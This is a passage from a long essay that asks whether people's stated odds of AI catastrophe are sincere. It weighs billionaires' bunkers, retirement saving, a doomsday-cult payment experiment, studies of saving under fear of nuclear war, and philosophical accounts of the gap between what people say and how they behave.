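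Dario Amodei, whose estimate is 25%, also left a leading AI company to found his own. Both men wanted to do the research their own way, and both could expect to become very rich if their companies succeeded. If LeCun secretly put extinction at 20%, he would still have had no financial reason to stay at Meta, because extinction would make a Meta salary as worthless as AMI shares. He would have had a moral reason not to build the technology, so founding AMI is some evidence that he isn't hiding a high estimate. But Amodei's example shows that people with high estimates can find a justification for building it anyway.

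### What technology billionaires have bought

To tell whether a shelter reveals a worry that its owner doesn't admit in public, we need to know what the owner bought and what they were afraid of.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has a compound of about 1,400 acres on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, with an underground space of about 5,000 square feet. He confirms that the space exists but denies that it is a doomsday bunker, according to the BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* A Business Insider article reposted by Sarkari Forms quotes him as calling it "a hurricane shelter or whatever". Wired reported that the shelter would have its own energy and food supplies. Fortune (2024) attributes the idea of "a vast underground city" to speculation by anonymous workers. None of them was in a good position to know, because different crews worked on separate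 projects and weren't allowed to talk to each other.

Zuckerberg has also bought 11 properties in Palo Alto, California, and is apparently adding 7,000 square feet underground. His building permits list the spaces as basements, though some neighbours call them a bunker. None of these accounts includes a p(doom) from him or any statement that he is preparing for AI. He reportedly began work in Hawaii as early as 2014, eight years before ChatGPT's release, and a wish for privacy would explain the wall and the secrecy.

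Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, by Harrison Dupré, presents this as a stockpile for "AI-inflicted armageddon". The Russian news site RBC reported in November 2026 that Der Spiegel had also linked his supplies to a possible AI crisis. The Altman quote in Harrison Dupré's article doesn't mention AI. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, and antibiotics treat infections, so these supplies suit a nuclear war or an epidemic better than a hostile superintelligence. Altman may have had AI in mind as well, since it could help cause either.

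In 2023, according to Business Insider, he said that he had "structures" but no bunker, and that none of it would help "if AGI goes wrong". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most tasks.) If he doesn't expect his supplies to save him from an AI takeover, they aren't evidence of how likely he thinks one is.

Billionaires' property in New Zealand is also often cited as a sign of fear. The investor Peter Thiel became a citizen in 2011 after spending only 12 days there, according to RTÉ, but his plan for a bunker-like lodge ran into trouble, according to The Conversation. In a New Yorker article discussed by The American Conservative, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman made the often-quoted guess that at least half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have some kind of "apocalypse insurance". He compared the decision to buying a holiday home. An estate agent quoted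 in NZEDGE's *Inside the Billionaire Doomsday Business Plan* said that his wealthy clients liked being far away at times of geopolitical tension, and that none of them talked about the end of the world.

Osnos's 2017 interviews are the best evidence on motives. The executives he met feared epidemics, earthquakes, civil unrest and a temporary collapse of government. Their main worry about AI was that people who lost their jobs to it would turn on the people who built it, a fear Levchin called "the pitchforks". Someone could expect such a revolt while giving AI no chance of causing extinction. Some owners also simply like the idea of a private refuge. Douglas Rushkoff, who has written a book about bunker owners, told BBC Science Focus that they act from desire as much as from fear (*Here are the new luxury (and very weird) doomsday bunkers*).

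### Insuring against a 0.1% risk

Even a shelter built purely because of AI could fit a low estimate of the risk. Yishan Wong, a former head of Reddit, told The New Yorker that wealthy technologists see collapse as "a remote event, but one with a very severe downside", and that it is logical for them to spend a fraction of their fortune preparing for it. The Billfold's *Prepping For The Apocalypse When You Have a Lot of Money* (2017) reprints his remarks.

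A $10 million shelter costs 0.1% of a $10 billion fortune. The same share of a family's $200,000 is $200, roughly the price of some smoke alarms and a fire extinguisher. Buying a shelter doesn't show that a billionaire expects a catastrophe, just as buying smoke alarms doesn't show that a family expects a fire.

The table shows how likely a disaster has to be before the shelter is worth buying. The figures are illustrative and assume logarithmic utility, a shelter that gives the owner a 50% chance of surviving a disaster that would otherwise kill them, and an owner who values surviving as much as a 150-fold increase in wealth.

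| Owner's fortune | Share spent on a $10 million shelter | Lowest chance of disaster that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.4% |
| $100 million | 10% | 4% |

At a 0.1% risk, the shelter is therefore worth buying for someone with $10 billion but not for someone with $100 million. The risk in the last column covers every disaster in which the shelter would help, including wars and epidemics, so AI's share could be close to zero. Henry, the safety researcher who spent less than $10,000 on his shelter, may have made a bigger sacrifice than a billionaire with an underground mansion.

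### Ilya Sutskever's bunker

The most famous AI bunker is one that nobody is known to have built. In the summer of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, began a sentence to a group of new researchers with "Once we all get into the bunker". When one of them asked what he meant, he replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", adding that going in would be optional. The journalist Karen Hao reports the exchange in a passage reprinted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*

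Hao heard about the remark from the researcher who was there, and two other people told her that Sutskever often mentioned such a bunker, so he probably talked about it more than once. Neither he nor OpenAI had responded to a request for comment when Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) covered the story in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*.

By Hao's account, he thought that governments all over the world would want such a powerful technology, and that the scientists who built it would need a bunker to protect them from other people. His remark is evidence that he expected AGI soon and thought it might start a violent struggle. A bunker would have been pointless if he had been sure that AI would kill everyone, but his remark doesn't show how likely he thought that was.

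### Elon Musk's advice on retirement

In January 2026, Elon Musk told listeners of the podcast *Moonshots* not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years". He expects AI and robots to produce so much that everyone can have whatever they want, including better medical care than anyone gets now (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). A few weeks earlier, he had predicted that "money disappears as a concept" (Fortune, 2025).

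Musk's estimate of catastrophe isn't low, but the 10–20% chance of annihilation he gave The Economist in July isn't enough on its own to justify this advice. Even with a state pension worth 40% of wages, saving nothing is optimal in the logarithmic model only if there is at least a 60% chance that savings will be useless. The possibility of abundance would therefore have to add at least 40 percentage points to Musk's chance of annihilation.

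HousingWire quotes Musk saying that saving will be irrelevant "if any of the things that we said are true". Even with that condition, the claim is too strong, because savings would matter more than they do now in a future of mass job loss. Musk himself warned that abundance might come with social unrest. His advice is also weak evidence of what he believes, since he is the world's richest person and loses nothing if it is wrong. Listeners who follow it could lose a great deal, as only 55% of American adults have enough savings to cover three months of expenses.

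Anyone who followed the advice would stop saving for retirement, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, who gives catastrophe about an 80% chance. A lack of savings therefore doesn't show whether someone expects catastrophe. Attitudes to health might be more revealing, because people who expect AI to cure most diseases within a decade have an excellent reason to exercise and stop smoking so that they live long enough to benefit, while people who expect everyone to die by then have much less reason to do so.

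## How people behaved when they expected other disasters or their own death

Harold Camping, who ran the Christian broadcaster Family Radio in California, announced that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May 2011, when God would take true believers up to heaven, and that the world would end five months later. His followers, unlike almost everyone who fears AI, could therefore name the date after which they expected not to need money.

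Four economists tested how firmly Family Radio members believed in the date by offering them a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum, up to $500, about four weeks later, when Judgment Day would have passed (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016, *The economics of faith*). They gave the same choice to Seventh-day Adventists, whose church also expects Christ to return soon but sets no date. The samples were small, with about two dozen Family Radio members and roughly as many Adventists.

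Nearly all the Family Radio members preferred the $5 now, even to $500 later. Most of the Adventists would wait for far less than $500. As far as Augenblick and colleagues know, nobody had used money to measure religious beliefs this way before.

Someone who finds money as useful in four weeks as today should choose $5 now over $500 in four weeks only if they see less than a 1% chance of being around to spend the $500. Ordinary impatience hardly changes this. If a person would normally want $10 in four weeks to give up $5 now, refusing the $500 would still imply that they were at least 98% sure of the prophecy.

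The test was unusually clean because believers received the $5 while they could still spend it, and nobody had to trust them to repay anything. Judgment Day fell between the two payment dates, so a member who privately expected it a year later would have done better to wait. Because the members were nearly certain, they should have wanted at least a hundred times as much money to wait, whereas someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe before retirement should save only slightly less than a colleague who sees no danger. If the members had refused the later payment because they were religious or doubted that the economists would pay, many of the Adventists should have refused it too.

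The members might still have been less sure than their refusals suggest. Augenblick and colleagues model faith on Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is worthwhile even if God probably doesn't exist, because the reward would be so great. A member who privately gave the prophecy only a 30% chance could have refused the $500 for fear that planning for June would count as doubt and might keep them out of heaven. People worried about AI may want to look loyal to their friends, but they don't have this religious reason to overstate their p(doom).

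Camping's followers were a small, committed group and may be quite different from people who express similar beliefs in an opinion poll. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people around the world thought the end was near, and 8% named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans or made sure to visit their families, and the post concludes that they weren't really believers. It offers no data on what they did, but if even a tenth of the 8% had borrowed heavily, lenders would surely have noticed. Someone who agrees with a pollster about the Mayan calendar has usually given the matter much less thought than someone who attends Family Radio meetings or has spent years studying AI.

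### Nuclear war and saving

Fear of nuclear war is a closer parallel to fear of AI, because people thought war was possible rather than certain and didn't know when it might happen. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or higher (Russett and Slemrod, 1992, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*). By 1989, the share had fallen to 29%.

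For someone 25 years from retirement who expected such a war to kill them, a 50% estimate would have justified cutting saving from 20% of income to about 4%, as it does for Nate Soares. Half the country made no such cut. Many people may have expected to survive a war, and others may have said "50%" to mean that they had no idea. Giving a frightening number and carrying on much as before was normal in the United States forty years ago.

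Fear of war could still have reduced saving by a smaller amount. The economist Joel Slemrod looked for such an effect in several kinds of data. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986), he added measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation for American saving after the Second World War, and found that people saved less when the perceived threat was greater. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves closer to midnight when it thinks the danger has grown. The clock had moved only about a dozen times by then, and taxes, inflation and pensions had changed a great deal over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in saving was due to fear. The clock also reflects the *Bulletin*'s view of the danger, which may differ from the public's.

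Slemrod's *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) compared nineteen countries. Where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 percentage points higher, the private saving rate was about 4.1 points lower.

A fall of 4.1 points is too large to come mainly from the people who became afraid saving less. Suppose an extra 10% of a population comes to see a 50% chance of dying in a war before retirement. If they each cut their saving from 20% of income to 11%, the national rate falls by 0.9 points. Even if they stop saving altogether, it falls by only 2 points. For it to fall by 4.1 points, they would also have to spend existing savings, or everyone else would have to become more frightened too.

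A simpler explanation is that the countries differed in other ways. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, Americans had exceptionally high expectations of nuclear war and one of the lowest saving rates in the industrialized world. But Americans could also borrow easily, and with only nineteen countries, one or two unusual ones can greatly affect the result. If the estimate applied to changes over time, the 23-point fall in the Gallup figure should have raised American saving by about 9 percentage points, but the personal saving rate fell during the 1980s.

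Russett and Slemrod avoided these problems by comparing individuals within one country. In telephone surveys from April and October 1990, people who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were significantly less likely to be adding to their savings rather than running them down. They also planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. The pattern remained after adjusting for many demographic, economic and psychological differences, so the explanation probably isn't just that gloomy people save less. But financial trouble may have made people more afraid of everything, including war.

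This is the closest the nuclear research comes to a survey that asks the same people for both their p(doom) and their saving rate. It makes it more plausible that fear of a shared catastrophe affects saving, but it provides little evidence on whether people respond as much as their stated probabilities would justify.

### Beliefs about one's own death

Many more surveys have asked people how long they expect to live. A 28-year-old American man has a 99.4% chance of surviving another five years but believes the chance is 92.8%, according to *YOLO* (Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, 2019). Older people overestimate their chances. A 68-year-old with a 71.4% chance of reaching 78 believes the chance is 82.4%.

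The average man in his late twenties thinks he is about twelve times as likely to die as he really is. His belief works out at about 1.5% a year, higher than the 1% a year implied by Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Critics who expect people with estimates like Hubinger's to live visibly differently should expect the same of these young men.

The difference appears in savings instead. Heimer and colleagues put people's own survival beliefs into a standard model of saving over a lifetime. Young people in the model save 26% less than they would if they knew their true chances of survival, and retired people spend their savings 27% more slowly. The model also fits actual spending data much better with these beliefs than with the true odds. In the simple savings formula, a worker who saw about a 30% chance of catastrophe before retirement would also save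 26% less.

The 26% comes from a model, not from measured savings. In the survey data, people's beliefs about survival were also related to how much they saved, as the model predicts. *Subjective Beliefs, Saving, and Spending for Retirement* (Heimer 2024) also cites a 2006 study in which the economist David Bloom and colleagues found that people who thought they were more likely to survive built up more wealth. Part of this relationship could exist because wealth makes people expect to live longer, since rich people live longer and may know it.

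Heimer and colleagues think that young people overestimate their risk of dying because they think of dramatic causes of death, such as plane crashes and natural disasters, while older people think of illness and ageing. Showing people the official statistics didn't change their expectations. A young person's vague sense that they may not live to be old could already include some fear of war or AI. Researchers who asked only for p(doom) might miss this vague sense, and those who added p(doom) to the person's estimate of their own risk of death could count the same fear twice.

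Someone who expects only their own death can still save for their heirs, even when death is close. Wojciech Kopczuk's *Bequest and Tax Planning* (2007) examined the estate tax returns of wealthy Americans and found that those who died after an illness lasting months or years left estates 15–20% smaller than those who died suddenly. Medical bills and lost income didn't explain the difference. Much of it seems to have come from tax planning, such as giving money to heirs early, rather than from people spending the money on themselves.

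Even these people, whose illness often gave them clear warning, kept most of their wealth until they died. They may have wanted security in case they lived longer than expected, or they may have liked being rich. Someone who assigns a high probability to AI catastrophe but is unwilling to spend their savings is behaving much like a person with a fatal illness, except that they would have no heirs to benefit from the money.

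Younger people respond more clearly when they learn they will die early. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, studied people at risk of Huntington disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation. Those who learned they carried it completed less education and job training than those who learned they didn't. Since both groups started with the same risk, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys on nuclear war.

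It also supports checking people's pensions and long training for signs that they expect an early end. But a mutation carrier knows that the disease will almost certainly come and roughly when, and expects years of disability before death. A student who gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance by 2050 has much less reason to leave university.

### The kind of end people expect

People who expect the world to end on the same date can still respond in opposite ways, depending on what they think will cause it and whether they think they can do anything about it. The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues studied these differences in *End of world beliefs are common*. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they surveyed 1,409 Americans from five religious groups and a nonreligious one. Nearly a third thought the world would end in their lifetime.

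The questionnaire covered how close people think the end is, whether humans or a divine force will cause it, how much influence they personally have over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Each participant then read about one type of global risk, such as economic collapse, pandemics or technological dangers including unregulated AI. They rated how serious the risk was, how much harm they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme measures such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget on the problem (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*).

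People who thought the end of the world was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. Those who expected humans to cause it also took the risks more seriously, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support preventive measures. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*, people who felt they had some personal control over the outcome were more willing to accept drastic government intervention. These patterns remained after Billet and colleagues adjusted for neuroticism, political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories.

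The researchers were puzzled that people who expected the end of the world to be a good thing could tolerate more risk but also gave more support to extreme action. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can cope with threats that distress others. Some people who build AI similarly fear a catastrophe, hope for an age without disease and think their work will help decide which one comes. A survey of the American public is weak evidence about why they chose their careers, but it does show that people who fear a disaster can both accept risk and demand action.

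UC Irvine presents the findings as a challenge to the idea that people who expect the end soon care less about the future. But the findings don't conflict with the research on saving, because Billet and colleagues asked about public policy. A person who thinks the world may end in 2035 can stop paying into a pension and still want the government to spend heavily on preventing it. People can also support martial law in a questionnaire without giving anything up, so their answers are better evidence of what they want done than of what they would sacrifice themselves.

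### Offering AI researchers the same choice

Economists would learn almost nothing from offering AI researchers the same choice as Camping's followers, between $5 now and more money in four weeks. The table shows the smallest later payment that someone should accept instead of $5 now. It assumes the same risk every year, no other reason for impatience, and no use for money after a catastrophe.

| Stated probability over ten years | Payment after four weeks | Payment after ten years |
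|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.00 | $5.56 |
| 50% | $5.03 | $10 |
| 99% | $5.18 | $500 |

Even the professor at the festival, who gave a probability of 99%, should wait four weeks for an extra quarter. He should want $500 only if he had to wait ten years. Over that long, ordinary impatience can also lead someone who sees no danger to ask for a lot of extra money, if they discount the future by a few more percentage points a year than their colleagues.

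A comparison group like the Adventists could deal with this, but it would have to be much bigger. Suppose researchers' annual discount rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points (an assumed figure). An experiment with a ten-year delay would then need about 1,400 people in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing people who see a 10% chance of catastrophe in that time from people who see no danger. About 35 in each group would be enough for people who see a 50% chance.

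The economists would also have to choose the delay without knowing when each researcher expects the danger to begin. Someone who expects it in 2033 should answer a question about 2030 as a sceptic would. Offering several delays would help, because the payment a person requires should rise fastest across the years they consider most dangerous.

The belief that people can prevent the catastrophe is harder to deal with. Camping's followers couldn't postpone Judgment Day by giving away their $5. But a researcher who gives extinction only a 5% chance might still take the early money to donate it, if they think safety work is urgent. Greg Colbourn did this when his bet brought €10,000 to PauseAI. The economists could offer non-transferable restaurant vouchers instead of cash. Someone who would rather have one dinner this month than five in 2036 can't be planning to donate it, although they may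 be choosing it out of hunger rather than because they expect a catastrophe.

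## Whether a mismatch shows that the stated number is insincere

Camping's followers turned down $500, which is strong evidence that they took the date seriously. Hardly anyone who fears AI has faced such a clear test, so critics argue from ordinary choices instead. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A sincere, rational person who gave this probability would do A.
2. This person doesn't do A.
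3. So this person isn't sincere.

If both premises are true, the person must be either insincere or not fully rational, but the argument doesn't show which, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Many smokers agree that cigarettes cause cancer, and people rarely accuse them of lying about it. Critics have more reason to expect consistency from people who pride themselves on acting on their beliefs, as many on LessWrong do, but those people can also be lazy or confused.

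### Whether the action follows from the number

The first premise is often false. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether that risk was a reason not to invest in a pension, and pointed out that humanity would still have almost a 90% chance of surviving until 2030. In the logarithmic savings model, a 10% chance of catastrophe before retirement lowers the best saving rate only from 20% to 18%, so a critic who expects a visible change in saving has chosen the wrong A.

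The right A also depends on what the person wants. Caplan expects sincere pessimists to borrow and enjoy themselves, Cowen expects them to buy put options, and others expect them to campaign. One person who replied to Annapurna's question about retirement was being more careful with money, to get through a strange period if humanity survives it. If critics pick A only after learning what someone hasn't done, everybody fails, including a person who stopped saving but kept their job and one who quit their job but kept their pension.

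A dispute from autumn 2026 shows how easily inferring insincerity from a mismatch can go wrong. Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate with money at stake, as Pinker (2026) recounts in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Pinker calls most of the extinction scenarios preposterous, yet he refused. If the critics' reasoning were sound, his refusal would show that he privately thinks Alexander has a point.

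But in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker gave other reasons for refusing: formal debates reward clever put-downs, the result depends on who is in the audience, and people should bet on verifiable predictions rather than on persuasion. His refusal is therefore almost no evidence of what he believes about AI. People with high estimates who refuse to bet on extinction have at least as good a reason.

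Someone who sincerely expects AI to cause extinction can still reject violence against the people building it because violence is wrong. They can also expect it to be useless, since other companies would carry on and the public would turn against the cause. Nonviolence is therefore no evidence of insincerity, although some critics argue that anyone who truly expected extinction would use violence.

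### Sincere judgements that don't reach the pension

Even when the first premise is true, lying is only one possible explanation of a mismatch. Ruth, an imaginary 40-year-old computer scientist, says there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone before she retires. She saves 20% of her pay, as she did before she heard of the danger. Under the logarithmic formula, she would save 11%, and a greater fear of poverty would raise that to 17%. In this example, none of her other aims or expectations explains the gap.

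Ruth may never think about AI when she thinks about her pension. Her 50% would then be a compartmentalised belief, one she sincerely affirms but doesn't use in everyday decisions. *The Limits of the Doxastic* (Crane and Farkas, 2022) mentions "fragmentation" among philosophers' explanations for gaps between belief and conduct. On this view, people store their beliefs in separate groups, and a decision may draw on only one group.

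In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a more ordinary example. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but he drives towards it anyway on each of the next two mornings. Still, he isn't lying when he tells his colleagues that the bridge is closed.

Ruth could go on making her mistake for decades, whereas Ben finds out about his each time he sees the bridge. A friend could test this explanation by mentioning her p(doom) while she is choosing her contribution rate. If she is surprised by the connection and lowers the rate, she probably believed the number all along. If she sees the connection and still chooses 20%, compartmentalisation can't be the whole explanation.

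Her feelings may also not match her judgement. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) describes visitors to a glass walkway about 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. They wouldn't step onto the glass unless they believed it would hold, but some are terrified. They aren't lying, and they haven't forgotten that the walkway is safe. Gendler calls the automatic response an "alief", a set of impressions, feelings and urges that a person's surroundings can set off whatever the person believes.

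Ruth's case is the reverse. She judges that she is in danger but feels safe because nothing in her office or street looks dangerous. This could explain why she sleeps well and why Bloom's professor could joke about human extinction.

Alief is a less convincing explanation of Ruth's pension. Gendler expects a person's bets and overall conduct to follow their beliefs, and an alief to show up in reactions such as flinching and hesitating. Choosing a contribution rate is usually a considered decision, though an alief might still have some influence on it. Gendler sets her own watch five minutes fast and finds that this makes her hurry, even though she knows the real time. A pension statement with a projected income for 2053 might similarly make Ruth feel that she will be there to spend it.

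### Whether Ruth believes it

Philosophers disagree about how to describe people whose conduct doesn't match their judgements. Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a white professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet her black students never look bright to her, and she is more surprised when they make a good point than when other students do.

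Gendler's view implies that Juliet believes what she argues for and has an alief that conflicts with it. Other philosophers hold that people like Juliet really believe the opposite, that they switch between the two beliefs, or that they hold both at once. Schwitzgebel rejects all of these views. He thinks believing something means being disposed to act, feel and reason in many ways, and that Juliet has only some of the dispositions that go with believing in equality. He calls her case "in-between" and thinks a careful observer should describe what she tends to do instead of insisting that she either does or doesn't believe in equality.

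Ruth fits this account well. Saying that she believes in a 50% risk helps predict which side she will take in a debate, but her savings are easier to predict if we treat her as someone who sees no danger. Schwitzgebel adds that a single number often can't describe such a many-sided belief, which casts doubt on the idea of comparing a stated probability with one true credence.

Schwitzgebel's account also limits how many excuses a defender of Ruth can make. A skater who believes the ice is thin would normally warn other people. If he doesn't warn them because the sun is in his eyes and he can't see them, he still believes it. But if we allowed unlimited excuses, he points out, we could ascribe any belief to anyone. Suppose Ruth saves normally, does unrelated research, gives nothing to safety work, has never signed a letter about the risk, and has a separate excuse each time. If we still said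 she believes in a 50% risk, we could predict almost nothing from that belief except that she will say "50%".

### Believing that one ought to believe

Ruth might also think that a responsible computer scientist *should* give a high number. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this "belief in belief". According to a review of his work on religion in The New York Review of Books, the term means thinking that believing a doctrine is desirable, which is different from accepting it as true.

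In his essay *Belief in Belief*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests a way to detect when people don't expect what they claim to believe. He borrows the astronomer Carl Sagan's parable of a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. When they offer to listen for its breathing, he says it makes no sound, and when they suggest throwing flour in the air to reveal its outline, he says flour passes straight through it. Yudkowsky argues that the man must expect to find an ordinary garage, because he knows in advance which results he will have to explain away.

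Critics might see the same habit in people who always have a reason why their p(doom) shouldn't affect their savings, bets or investments, but having a reason ready is suspicious only if the reason is bad. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, and someone who has thought hard about extinction is likely to have that answer ready. A better test is whether Ruth expects to see anything that a sceptic doesn't. She might predict that AI agents will soon start evading their monitors more often, or name a result that would cut her estimate to 20%. If she can do neither, she may be holding on to the number without fully believing it.

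Personal sacrifices don't completely rule out belief in belief. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, think the sacrifices religious people make for their religion are likely to reflect a genuine belief of some sort, but add that it might be only a belief in belief. Similarly, someone could leave a good job because they think a decent person with their stated p(doom) would.

Georges Rey's "meta-atheism" is even closer to Cowen's suggestion that worried people sense "deep down" that AI won't be so bad. Rey (2009) proposes that many Western adults who know standard science and sincerely claim to believe in God are deceiving themselves, and at some level think the claim is false. If Ruth were deceiving herself in this way, she would be sincere in the ordinary sense, because she wouldn't know she was misleading anyone.

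The mismatch alone can't establish self-deception, since forgetfulness and habit would produce it too. But someone who is deceiving herself has a reason to avoid noticing the mismatch. If Ruth cheerfully agrees that she saves as though she will live to 90, and that this is odd, self-deception becomes less likely.

### Numbers that express a side, and numbers from other people

A person asked for their p(doom) in front of worried friends may say "50%" to show that they are on their friends' side, or to convey that the situation is an emergency. A sceptic who says "0.01%" may mean that the subject is ridiculous. Pinker says in *Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things* (The Free Press, 2024) that people overlook errors in arguments that make their own side look good, and that intelligence gives them little protection against this.

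An interviewer could check whether Ruth's 50% is sincere by asking her again in private, some months later and in different words. If she tells her friends 50% but writes 15% on an anonymous form, she probably chose the higher number to suit her friends. The interviewer could also ask about the parts separately. Suppose she gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving before she retires, and a 40% chance of then killing everyone in time. Multiplying these gives 24%, which would show that she hadn't worked out her 50% carefully, though an honest person could easily make the same mistake.

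Whether such an answer misleads anyone depends on how listeners take it. Friends who all understand "50%" as an expression of alarm aren't deceived, but a journalist who prints it in a table of forecasts may mislead thousands of readers, even though Ruth didn't intend that.

Someone's stated probability may come from other people's opinions rather than her own reasoning. In *Three Dimensions Of Belief* (2008), the philosopher Ted Everett imagines a student who has to write about whether the death penalty for murder is ever justified. The student reports that most past thinkers supported it and most experts today oppose it, and concludes, without any argument about punishment, that it has about a 20 or 30 percent chance of being justified. Everett calls the essay lousy, but relying on experts can be a sensible way to estimate something one doesn't understand.

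Ruth may similarly have taken her 50% from Paul Christiano because he knows far more about alignment than she does. She could be sincere and still have no idea how or when the catastrophe would happen, which would leave her little to plan around. Christiano's estimate assumes that AI has already reached human level, and she may have copied the number without that condition. If he cut his estimate to 20% and she immediately did the same, she was probably relying on his judgement.

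### Weakness of will and the wish to look normal

People often fail to do what they think best. This plausibly explains why someone who believes they should give a third of their income to safety research never does, or why someone who thinks they should leave a $700,000 job stays. It is an odd explanation for saving too much, because temptation usually makes people spend.

Procrastination would explain Ruth's case better. She may have meant to change her contributions for years but never found the form. By the logarithmic formula, ignoring the risk is about as bad for her as losing 3% of her spending during her career, and a loss that small is easy to put off dealing with. This explanation would gain support if a colleague offered to fill in the form and Ruth gratefully accepted.

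She may also want to be taken seriously. If she advises government officials and tells them that she has spent her pension on a trip around the world and a shelter, they might well decide that she is unstable and stop listening. Nate Soares did what critics ask for by not saving for retirement, and the headline of Gioino's article about him called him an "AI kills all humans guy". A worried person can therefore lose credibility with some people by saving and with others by not saving.

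This is a good reason for Ruth to keep her house, her job and her ordinary clothes, but doesn't explain her pension contributions very well. Hardly anyone outside her family sees her contribution rate, so she could reduce it without looking odd to other people. But if her husband puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, she may have to either save at the usual rate or argue with him about it every month.

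### Beliefs held as stories

Pinker has a more general explanation for why people affirm things that don't affect how they live. He told The Free Press that people are usually realistic about their immediate surroundings. If there is no food in the fridge, they go and buy some rather than imagine it is there. But for most of history, he argued, nobody could find out how life began or what powerful people said in private, and being wrong about these things made little difference to daily life, so people chose the story that was most uplifting or taught the best lesson. He had made much the same point in *Steven Pinker Thinks Your Sense of Imminent Doom Is Wrong* (The New York Times, 2021).

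The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier draws a similar distinction in *Not Born Yesterday* between intuitive beliefs, which guide behaviour directly, and reflective beliefs, which people can hold without drawing many practical conclusions from them. Pinker's example of conspiracy theorists can illustrate reflective beliefs. They claim that a ruthless group is suppressing the truth, yet they hand out leaflets about it on street corners. Pinker uses this to show that the theories are absurd, since a conspiracy that powerful would have silenced these people, but it also suggests that they don't expect to be in danger.

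A belief in AI catastrophe could be like this, especially for someone who knows it only from films and podcasts. The story has villains, heroes and a dramatic ending that nobody can check in advance. Pinker points out that each detail added to a story makes it less likely, though audiences tend to find it more believable. The professor at the festival gave such details when explaining how an AI might use bitcoin to bribe people into making a supervirus. That isn't a decisive objection to the professor's 99%, because the total would include every other way that AI could kill people.

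Pinker's explanation doesn't fit everyone. People who train AI systems for a living see what those systems can do, so their beliefs about AI are more like beliefs about the food in the fridge than beliefs about the origin of life. Kokotajlo stopped saving and later risked $2 million, which people rarely do for a belief they hold only as a story. If Pinker's account applies to AI, the gap between stated probabilities and conduct should be widest among people with no connection to the field. Nobody seems to have tested this. Low estimates could also be stories, since the idea that human ingenuity always wins in the end is at least as uplifting as a prediction of catastrophe.

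Pinker doesn't seem to have used the distinction against Alexander. In his letter he called Alexander's integrity "inspiring" and insisted that he was attacking an idea, not a person. His arguments were about AI itself, judging by Alexander's reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), which answers them in order. The first was that worried people wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing. Pinker opens his November essay by treating Alexander's estimate as a real forecast, and compares it with Marco Rubio's chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

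Alexander accused Pinker of personally attacking worried people by calling them paranoid, or promoting others who did, and by suggesting that they were afraid only because they were male. Pinker denied this. But even if he had done so, he would have been accusing them of bad judgement, not of lying, since a paranoid person really does believe in the danger.

Pinker's older criticisms also assume that worried people mean what they say. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that discussions of the threat had lost touch with sources of knowledge outside "the theater of the imagination". He blamed a habit of piling one dubious assumption on another, which a sincere person can have.

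In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker worried that predictions of doom would make people fatalistic and unwilling to make sacrifices. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* reproduces a passage that cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the world's grim future meant focusing on themselves and those they love. These were only questionnaire answers, but Pinker's worry makes sense only if such beliefs can affect what people do.

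### How much one choice should change an observer's mind

These explanations make normal saving weaker evidence of lying, but they don't make it worthless. How much it should count depends on how common it is among sincere people compared with insincere people.

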